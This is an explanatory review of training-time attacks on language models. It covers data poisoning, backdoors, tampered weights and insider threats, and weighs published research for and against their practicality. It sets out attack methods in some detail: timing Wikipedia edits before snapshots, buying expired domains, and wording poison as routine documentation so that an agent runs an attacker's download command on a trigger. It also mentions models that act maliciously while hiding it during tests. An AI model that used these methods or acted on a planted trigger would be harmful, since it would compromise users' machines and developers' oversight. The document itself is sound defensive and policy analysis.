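# Attacks on AI models during training: poisoned data, tampered weights and insiders

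## How language models are trained and who can tamper with them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it on examples instead of writing rules for its behavior. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds. Someone who can alter the examples, the training process or the weights can change the model before it is used. Doing so is called a training-time attack. The best-known form is data poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An inference-time attack works through the inputs the model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in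 a web page or file that the model reads while doing a task).

Researchers disagree about how much training-time attacks matter. Some think outsiders can poison real models cheaply. Others consider data poisoning mainly an academic problem, and still others worry most about insiders, people with legitimate access to a developer's data, training code or weights. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model is made and who can alter it at each stage.

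### From web page to base model

Few developers have documented a training run as fully as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published the weights, data and code of its Olmo 3 models. The accompanying paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), lets readers follow text from the web into a model.

Ai2 started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, and Ai2 dropped the lowest-scoring pages and included top-scoring ones up to seven times in the final mix. The mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Common Crawl supplied 76% of them, academic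 PDFs about 14%, code from GitHub about 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Anyone with a website, a forum account or a code repository can contribute text to this stage of training. The text has to pass the filters, but Ai2 built them to remove junk, and a fluent page with a malicious purpose is not junk by any of the measures above. A high quality score might even cause the page to be included several times. Exact deduplication limits what an attacker gains by repeating a page, since it reduces a thousand copies to one.

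Commercial developers disclose much less, though EU law now requires them to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages that the company's own crawler collected, datasets that third parties posted online, and private datasets from partners. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a similar list and names GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Neither summary gives proportions. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, in its project *GPAI Training Transparency*, found such summaries vague and incomplete and, in a preliminary count, identified 46 models without one.

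Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, turns this text into a model. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 1% gives a penalty of about 4.6 and a probability of 90% gives about 0.1. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this across the whole dataset. Data poisoning works because the penalty doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or why. If a planted pattern helps to predict planted text, learning the pattern lowers the penalty, so the model tends to learn it.

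This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips. The most advanced models take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer who discovers poisoned data afterwards therefore cannot easily retrain the model from scratch.

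Many developers then train the model on a smaller set of better material, a step known as midtraining. Much of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining set came from other models, including reasoning traces from QwQ, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its own earlier models and some third-party ones. Anyone who controls a model that generates training data could use that data to tamper with the next model.

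### From base model to product

Post-training covers the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts, using the same penalty as before. The datasets are tiny compared with the web crawl. Olmo 3's assistant version used 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe. About 302,000 of those came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, so the people who typed those prompts wrote some of the training data. Commercial developers also draw on their own users. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and it also hires vendors and experienced professionals to write examples of real work.

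The next stage is preference training, in which an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. In the classic method, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. An annotator who deliberately picks the worse answer skews the scores, which pushes the assistant toward worse answers. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through data-work platforms to select preferred answers.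 Anthropic may also use a chat in training when a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Reinforcement learning, the general technique of rewarding a model for good outputs, also works without human judges. In mathematics and programming, a checker can grade the answers automatically. The inputs at this stage are tasks, graders and simulated environments. Whoever writes them decides what the model is rewarded for, so a rigged grader would train the model as effectively as a correct one.

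When developers release a model, they either keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually go on fine-tuning after release, partly on what users tell them, and other people fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes and upload the results. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count over 250 million downloads of Hugging Face's four most popular models. Anyone who can alter a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, can change the weights directly without using poisoned data. Microsoft distinguishes this from hiding malware in a model's files. Ordinary security scanners are built to catch such malware, but altered weights contain no malicious code for them to find.

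### Attackers by access

Jailbreaking, which targets a finished model, is a useful baseline for comparing attacks during training. A jailbreaker can choose only the model's inputs, but sees the reply within seconds and can reword the prompt and try again. A successful jailbreak affects the conversation in which it occurs but doesn't change the model for other users.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists three attackers in addition to this one: an outsider who posts malicious data or redistributes a doctored model, a malicious insider, and a malicious developer. The outsider category covers people with very different reach, so it helps to separate them.

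A member of the public who posts on the web has the least control. They cannot see which pages survive the filters or choose what surrounds their text in training, and they may wait months for a model to test. Still, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that text injected by outsiders can reach pretraining data at practical scale, and suggested that languages with little text online may be easier to saturate. If the poisoning works, then unlike a jailbreak, it changes the model's weights and reaches every user.

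Annotators, contractors and users whose feedback enters training influence the model more directly than people who publish web pages. Olmo 3's preference data held about 150,000 pairs, so a contractor who labeled 1,500 of them would control about 1% of the set. By comparison, 1,500 web pages would make up about 0.00004% of the documents in the pretraining mix, though researchers disagree about whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. Unlike someone who jailbreaks a model, an annotator influences how it answers other people. But annotators work under the developer's supervision, and their choices must pass whatever quality checks it runs.

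The supplier of a dataset or checkpoint delivers a finished product. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden behavior in AI models, treats data and models as a supply chain for this reason. Unlike someone who posts poisoned text on the web, a checkpoint supplier can test the planted behavior as freely as a jailbreaker tests prompts, and release the checkpoint only when the behavior works.

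An insider can also add data after the filters have run, change the training code, or replace a checkpoint, and may know which tests the model will face. They could use this access to plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or group. If the developer itself is the attacker, outside checks are weak even if it publishes everything. Zingg and colleagues point out that training frontier models is not deterministic. The same code run on the same data yields different weights, so even a skeptic who could afford to repeat the run would not get a matching file.

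Experiments usually assume that the attacker already has some of this access. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) tabulated the assumptions behind published attacks in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. Most of the attacks require the ability to insert or modify part of the data, but no access to the model. They argue that researchers have not justified even this assumption, because developers clean web data thoroughly and produce post-training data under supervision. Their objection is much stronger for attackers who are strangers on the web than for contractors or insiders, whose jobs give them access.

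### What attackers want

The simplest aim is to make the model worse. An attacker might mislabel training examples to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with attacks that leave ordinary accuracy intact. Developers measure accuracy constantly, so they would probably never release a badly degraded model.

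A subtler attacker wants to shift the model's opinions for every user, for example by making it more favorable toward a company or a government. The slant appears whenever the subject comes up, with no secret condition needed to trigger it. This is difficult for the developer to detect because most matters of opinion have no answer key, so a small shift can pass for the model's ordinary leanings.

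Most of the research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload. A trigger can be a string of characters or a date, and Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers based on a topic or writing style.

Suppose an attacker slips examples into the supervised fine-tuning data of a recipe assistant. Each example pairs a cooking question that happens to mention a lighthouse with a sound recipe followed by a limerick about a cat. No other recipe in the data ends in a limerick. The mention of a lighthouse (the trigger) is the only feature that predicts the limerick (the payload), so the model learns to add one when a question mentions a lighthouse.

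Suppose the developer learns of this and tests the model once on each of 200 questions that mention lighthouses. The model writes a limerick in 184 cases, so the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears, is 92%. On another 1,000 questions that don't mention lighthouses, the model writes only one limerick, and its recipes are as good as those of a model trained without the poison. A developer who hadn't thought to test lighthouses would have seen only this second set of results and released the model.

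The attack success rate is the probability, over test prompts x, that the model's response to T(x) falls in B, where T adds the trigger and B is the set of responses that count as the payload. A reported rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a payload appears in one response out of ten and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

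Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small open-weight models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 2% of these refusal examples by adding a fixed phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Before any preference training, the attack success rate exceeded 90%, scored on one response per prompt. Without the phrase, the rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. The 90 poisoned examples were 2% of the refusal examples but less than 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set, so the poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the data) depends on which total is used.

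### Origins

Data poisoning predates language models. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of data points with a boundary. The position of the boundary depends on the few points nearest to it. They showed that an attacker could degrade the classifier, raising its error rate, by adding well-chosen points to the training data. Backdoors in deep neural networks followed in 2017. Fendley and colleagues recount that Tianyu Gu and colleagues digitally placed stickers on stop signs in a classifier's training images. The classifier then misclassified signs with the sticker and classified others normally.

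A backdoored image classifier can only give a wrong label, but a backdoored language model can be made to output any text, including code that someone then runs. Much of the training text now comes from strangers, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Training also happens in stages, each of which gives a new group of people a chance to influence the model. However, an attacker who poisons an early stage does not control the later ones, and He and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and preference training may dilute or overwrite what the attacker planted.

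## The case that data poisoning is a practical danger

Some security researchers think that an outsider with modest resources could plant behavior in a commercial language model, and that developers should prepare for this before anyone tries it. Their argument rests mostly on four papers. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether a stranger could get malicious examples into the datasets that developers download (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*). Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether behavior planted in pretraining survives post-training (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Their team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.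 Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*).

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, is an author of all four papers, and several of his co-authors worked on more than one, so the papers are closer to one research program than to four independent confirmations. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 who are outside that group, has since supported part of the case.

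Those who consider data poisoning a practical danger argue that anyone can publish text that a model may later train on. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely grows as the training corpus grows, so larger models offer more openings. Clean post-training does not reliably remove the poison's effects. One successful attack reaches every user of the model, and if the model is an agent, the attack affects its actions as well as its text. Each premise has some experimental support, but the experiments used different poisons on different models, and nobody pretrained a poisoned model close in size to the most advanced ones.

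### Anyone can publish

Like He and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers mostly take the attacker's access for granted. They suggest that this explains why, in 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and almost no real attacks.

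The 2023 paper describes two ways to poison training data. The first exploits image datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of the images in some popular datasets costs about $60. The second exploits Wikipedia's practice of publishing snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot before a moderator reverts it, and the malicious version then stays in that snapshot permanently, even after the live page is corrected.

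Only the Wikipedia attack bears directly on language models, because large text corpora such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves and not just their addresses. But Wikipedia is now a small part of the training data. Later work from Washington and Ai2 shows that comment sections, which exist on many kinds of site, could carry poison too. It estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on randomly chosen crawled pages would get the comment into a training corpus.

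The researchers measured these attacks by simulation. For ethical reasons, they vandalized no articles and posted no poisoned comments. They tested the comments against filters published by open developers, not the private filters of commercial companies. Carlini and colleagues accept that IP address bans and limits on rapid editing would probably stop anyone from reaching their estimate of 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Strangers' text almost certainly enters training data, but it is uncertain how much one attacker could place there without being noticed.

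### A fixed number of documents

The amount of text an attacker would need to poison used to look like the main protection for large models. Zhang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which they justified by calculating that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their corpus, and so could reach roughly 0.27% of the whole. The same calculation for Olmo 3, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the text, gives about 0.0026%. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the text, the growth of training corpora would be making attacks impractical.

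Souly and colleagues argue that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models output gibberish after a trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

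An attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus must place proportionally more documents as the corpus grows, but one who needs a fixed number must place only that many, however large the corpus becomes. Meanwhile, the number of pages that strangers can edit keeps growing, so by this reasoning larger models are easier to attack. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-wrote the paper, made much the same point in a passage quoted by The Independent, adding that an attacker could create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles fairly easily. The articles would be easy to write, but getting them past Wikipedia's editors would take the kind of timing that Carlini and colleagues describe.

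Anthropic weakens this premise in its own summary of the study by conceding that the number of documents was never the attacker's main limit. The hard part, it argues, is getting control of a page that a developer will use, and someone who can guarantee one such page can make it longer. If so, the finding matters mostly to attackers who must place text piece by piece on other people's sites, such as comment spammers, and is of little use to the owner of a large website that crawlers already visit.

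Experiments have shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant only for simple behaviors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training than to make it produce gibberish.

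### Surviving the developer's own training

People who see data poisoning as a practical danger can answer He and colleagues' objection about dilution with a few cases in which planted behavior survives post-training. Even if it doesn't always survive, those cases are enough to show that a developer can't count on post-training to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training: making the model produce gibberish, making it repeat confidential instructions, and biasing its comparisons of products or facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off safety training, did not measurably survive. Souly and colleagues found that their own backdoors mostly disappeared under a small simulation of alignment training, and they say they showed no attack persisting through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues credit both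 studies with showing behavior that survives post-training, but only Zhang's study showed this.

Hu and colleagues' own result is the strongest support for this premise. Their backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, and the finished agent still ran the attacker's command. How they wrote the poison seems to have mattered a great deal. Earlier attackers imitated conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. Hu and colleagues instead stated as fact, in ordinary technical documents such as change logs and forum answers, that the trigger calls for a certain command. They suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding but give the model no occasion to correct a false belief. This is a conjecture, though it fits the large gap they found between the two designs.

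### One success, many users

Some planted behavior can affect any user of the model without a trigger. For example, a model trained to give biased comparisons gives the slanted answer to anyone who asks which of two printers is better. Zhang and colleagues note that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products. A backdoor does need a trigger, but the attacker can leave it on a web page that an agent will read. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that the attacker does not have to supply, a file path containing a particular company's name. Anyone at that company who asked the agent to work on such a file could activate the backdoor by accident.

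Poisoning is more dangerous in agents because a computer executes their output. The command in the experiment downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker has to choose the command before the model trains, but can rewrite the script at any time, even long after the model's release. This removes most of the need to guess months ahead what would be useful to do.

Hu and colleagues score their attack generously. They run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the agent issues the command even once. They reason that a widely used agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Scale does help the attacker. A backdoor that fires in one triggered session out of a thousand would still compromise about a thousand machines across a million such sessions. But scale also makes the attack harder to hide, because a thousand agents contacting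 the same unfamiliar server would leave a thousand traces, and one alert administrator could be enough to expose it.

### Whether the premises hold together

Nobody has shown that 250 web pages can take over an agent. The 250 poisoned documents made models without post-training produce gibberish. To attack an agent, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. Their best result, a success rate of about 92% with 32 attempts per prompt, came from their largest model. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each, in a single training run.

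At the estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into a corpus, which is within reach of automated spam. Getting 500,000 in would take attempts on about 385 million pages. Better poison may narrow this gap, as it did between 2024 and 2026, but for now the dangerous attack takes far more attempts than the easy one.

The other large extrapolation is from small models to the most advanced ones. Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, saw the attack strengthen at each step, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They say the most consequential open question is how the attack's persistence changes with model size. Other results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that make them leak their instructions, but saw no clear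 pattern for the other attacks they tested. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that larger models kept less of a planted bias after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times its size kept under 15%. These studies used different kinds of poison, and a bias may fade where a specific rule does not. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether larger models are more or less vulnerable.

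The effect of corpus size is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, while the pretraining mix for Olmo 3 contained 5.9 trillion. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they didn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues also left out midtraining.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end. Only a company training a very large model can run this test, which would let researchers measure most of what they now extrapolate.

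### Why publish, and why defend now

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their findings might encourage some attackers. They defend publication on the grounds that the attacks they used were already in the literature, and that they released no code or data and demonstrated no complete attack. The point about code is weaker than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues had already promised to release scripts for the attack that Souly and colleagues reproduced, and Hu and colleagues have published their code.

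Anthropic's better reason for publicizing the attack is that a poisoner has to commit to a text before the developer inspects the data and tests the trained model. With jailbreaks, the developer releases a model first and attackers adapt to it. Anthropic therefore calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" and concludes that publicity helps defenders more than attackers. A developer who believes that poisoning a large model takes millions of documents has no reason to look for an attack that uses only 250.

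The advantage exists only if the developer looks and knows what to look for. Hu and colleagues' poison reads like routine documentation, and their backdoored agents did as well on ordinary tests as clean ones. They conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison to be useful, but their results suggest that a less thorough filter could help. In the version with the rare string, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced the attack's success from 20% of prompts to 0.8%. A filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents would have had roughly the same effect, unless the attacker responded by posting ten times as many.

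Despite these concessions, people who hold this view have reasons to ask for defenses before a real attack occurs. Poisoned text that enters an archive today can stay there for years and reach models that nobody has yet planned, and a developer who finds it after pretraining faces an expensive repair. Some precautions are also cheap. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied about the problem, and six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints that let a downloader check whether an image has changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says that defenses will matter more as models become more capable, and gives this as a reason for releasing the results.

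Hu and colleagues go further and advise developers to assume that some poison will get through. They recommend running an agent in an isolated environment, giving it as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These measures also protect against prompt injection, so a developer could justify them even if the extrapolation to large models turned out to be wrong.

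## The case that data poisoning is mainly an academic problem

Skeptics accept that planted text can change a model, but they doubt that real attackers have the advantages researchers give them. Their writing mixes three claims: that outsiders cannot poison a commercial model, that they could but would gain more from other attacks, and that they could but ordinary precautions would limit the damage. Each claim takes different evidence to refute, and a skeptic who concedes that poisoning is feasible can still believe that it is manageable.

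Some of the best-known skeptical work concerns older kinds of model. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested attacks on image classifiers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discussed machine learning as ordinary companies used it, for example to detect fraud or malware. A paper by He and colleagues did address language models, but it appeared in February 2025, before the 250-document study and the agent backdoors. None of these researchers wants the research to stop, and He and colleagues suggest using poisoning techniques for other purposes, such as marking a model so that its owner can recognize a stolen copy.

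### Attacks that fail when conditions change

Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers and then changed the test conditions one at a time. In an attack called feature collision, the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an airplane, t, as a frog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a frog, b, and searches for an image x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖², where f(x) is the classifier's internal representation of x and β sets how closely x must resemble the original frog. The classifier represents the altered frog image almost as it represents the airplane. If it trains on several such images labeled "frog", it tends to label the airplane a frog too.

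Under conditions close to the original experiments, the four attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of 100 trials. Feature collision fell from 92% to 51% when training included routine steps such as randomly cropping and flipping the images, and to 7% when the researchers mirrored the airplane photograph. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network of a different design from the attacker's. This is partly because the attacker computes the formula's f on their own network, and two images that nearly coincide there may lie far apart in another.

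Poisoned text does not have this weakness. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design. But their results also depended heavily on the setup. In their largest model, the backdoor succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a company's name in a file path and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. Both figures are averages over three training runs, with 32 attempts per prompt.

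Schwarzschild and colleagues still judged that some recent poisoning methods should worry practitioners. When the attacker knew the network, one newer attack succeeded in 85% of trials on one dataset and 100% on another, but it succeeded in only about 10% against unfamiliar networks. They also rejected the poisoning rate as a measure of the attacker's budget, because success varied with the size of the dataset even when the rate stayed at 1%. Five years later, Souly and colleagues used a related point about language models to argue that large ones are easier to poison.

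### Access, filters and later training

Critics have long said that poisoning researchers assume attackers have too much access. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, cites an attack that requires control of almost the entire training set, and *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found from a questionnaire that companies seldom leave so much of their data open to change. He and colleagues make the same criticism of poisoning research on language models, since large developers keep their datasets private. With Meta's Llama models as their example, they describe how developers remove unsafe content, extract the main text of each page, and discard poor documents using both rules and models. Developers also supervise the production of post-training data, and companies that adapt a finished model usually collect small datasets of their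 own, which they can check closely.

Secrecy about training data is a weak obstacle to poisoning, because outsiders can add text to pages that developers are known to use. Filters and supervision are more serious obstacles.

The other objection from He and colleagues is that later training may overwrite the poison, since attackers cannot know what data and algorithms the later stages will use. Even worked examples in a user's prompt can weaken the planted behavior.

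Later experiments have answered part of this case. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated how often a stranger's comment would reach an open corpus, but no experiment has placed poison in a commercial one. The same study found that open filters discarded 94.5% of pages with poisoned comments, only slightly more than the 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. Developers' private filters remain untested. Hu and colleagues showed that a pretraining backdoor can survive clean post-training in small agents, but the question remains open for large ones. The objection about supervised post-training data still holds when the attacker is a stranger, because all of these experiments concern text from the web.

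Evidence on behavior planted during post-training is mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning roughly halved the success of a basic backdoor, but reinforcement learning did not reduce it further. Sanderson and colleagues also question the assumption that only one stage is poisoned, because separate attackers could tamper with the fine-tuning data and the preference data.

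He and colleagues asked researchers to show how malicious data could get into a real collection pipeline, and praised the Wikipedia attack of Carlini and colleagues for doing so. They also proposed studying an attacker who can poison only the pretraining data and needs the planted behavior to survive clean instruction tuning and preference training. Hu and colleagues ran almost exactly this test twenty months later, but they inserted the poison into the corpus themselves.

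Researchers could test the whole attack in one experiment by posting harmless invented text through public channels, with the consent of the sites' owners, and checking whether a finished commercial model shows the planted behavior. One success would refute the claim that poisoning is infeasible, but a failure would prove much less, because better poison might have worked.

### Replies to the 250-document study

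The finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model counts against the expectation that a huge corpus will dilute the poison. The published replies mostly question how widely it applies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex rule for stealing data.

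Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical challenge in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. They had one model answer ordinary prompts under the influence of a sentiment, such as love of the United Kingdom, and removed the answers that mentioned the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers took on the sentiment. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so they concluded that the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. The comparison suggests this but does not prove it, because the attack may already have reached its full effect with 2,000 poisoned examples.

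A commenter on their post suggested that clean data almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it doesn't make the model unlearn its response to that trigger. The same training would constantly counteract a general change of opinion. If this is right, an attacker can plant a hidden backdoor with a fixed number of poisoned documents, but swaying every user takes more of them as the corpus grows.

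Results from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* only partly fit this. When poison made up 0.001% of the pretraining tokens, a model of 1.3 billion parameters favored the attacker's chosen company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the study's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. The attack that needs only 250 documents may therefore be one of the easiest to remove by accident.

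Draganov and colleagues built an attack that defeated strong filters, and they are not skeptics about poisoning in general. But they complain that nobody can predict how much poison it would take to produce a sophisticated behavior, such as acting maliciously while hiding it during tests. They write that the field is "not much closer to understanding the actual, real-world, catastrophic threat model". Skeptics should therefore also be less confident that the necessary amount is more than an attacker could supply.

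### Whether anyone would bother

Raff and colleagues ask who would mount such attacks when easier ones exist. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital's medical images to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. That example concerns an attack on a finished model, but they similarly argue that if poisoning requires changing a lot of data, attackers would do better to spend their effort elsewhere.

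They support the argument with a simple cost model. Suppose a company's model has accuracy A, and a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. A robust model, built to resist attacks, has the same error rate on attacks as on other inputs, but its accuracy is only A − z. If every error costs the same, the two models do equally well when z = Ap. With A at 95% and p at 1%, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training it. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues set p at about zero, so almost any loss of accuracy makes the robust model the worse choice.

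They chose that value by judgment, and even a low p can justify giving up some accuracy if attacks are much more costly than ordinary errors. Suppose one input in a million is an attack, but each success costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error. By the same reasoning, the company could then accept a loss of about 0.94 percentage points of accuracy, nearly as much as in the first example. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A backdoor that runs an attacker's commands on users' computers could easily cost that much more than an ordinary error.

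They also point to a lack of real attacks. Among eight documented cases, they found no poisoning by anyone with only limited knowledge of the model. But they had excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence because a successful backdoor stays hidden until someone triggers it.

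To refute the claim that poisoning is a waste of effort, someone would have to show that it is the easiest way to reach a goal that attackers actually have. One real attack would not show this, since attackers sometimes choose badly. Prompt injection is probably a better way to hijack a particular agent, but it cannot make a model recommend a company's products to everyone who asks. People who want that are the most likely to find poisoning worthwhile.

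### Whether ordinary security is enough

Raff and colleagues also argue that companies can manage poisoning without specially hardened models. A company can attach a digital signature to each example and its label, which reveals any later change. It can also have several people label the same item, and restore an older copy of the data if it discovers an attack. An attacker would then have to corrupt new data at its source, or take a job as a labeler and mislabel enough items to matter without anyone noticing.

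These measures suit a labeled dataset that a company owns but work less well for web text. Pretraining text has no separate labels to sign or check. A signature shows that nobody has changed a page since the developer collected it, but not whether the page was already malicious. Returning to older data does not repair a model that has already trained on poisoned data.

Despite their general reassurance, Raff and colleagues advise governments, banks and companies that successfully supply models to other businesses to take attacks on machine learning seriously. Developers of commercial language models clearly belong to the last group. Raff and colleagues also expect such attacks to eventually become the easiest way to break in if companies improve only their conventional security.

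To refute the claim that poisoning is manageable, someone would have to get poison past a developer's real precautions and show that it could do serious harm before anyone contained it. Draganov and colleagues partly did this. They told a model exactly how their attack worked, had it inspect every example three times, and removed any example it flagged even once. The poison still worked, but it changed the fine-tuned model's opinions without causing serious harm. They had also supplied a large share of the fine-tuning data.

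Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor is more dangerous, but it does not refute the claim either. An agent in an isolated environment with few permissions could do little damage by following the attacker's command, though one with free access to a user's files and the internet would not be limited in this way.

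## The case that insiders are the greater danger

Most of the skeptics' objections to data poisoning are about access, so they have little force against someone who can already change the developer's data, training code or weights. Some researchers therefore think the more serious threat is an employee, a government that recruits or hacks one, or the company's own leadership.

### Theft and tampering

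Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means preventing unauthorized changes to it. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality and can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the developer's customers still get the same model. Someone who secretly alters the weights or the training data breaches integrity, and every customer gets the altered model even if no file leaves the company.

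Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that the field has neglected integrity. He writes that the research organization RAND made a strong case for protecting weights from theft, but that nobody has produced an equivalent framework for preventing tampering. Secrecy alone is not enough, because a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still train on a file that an employee had doctored.

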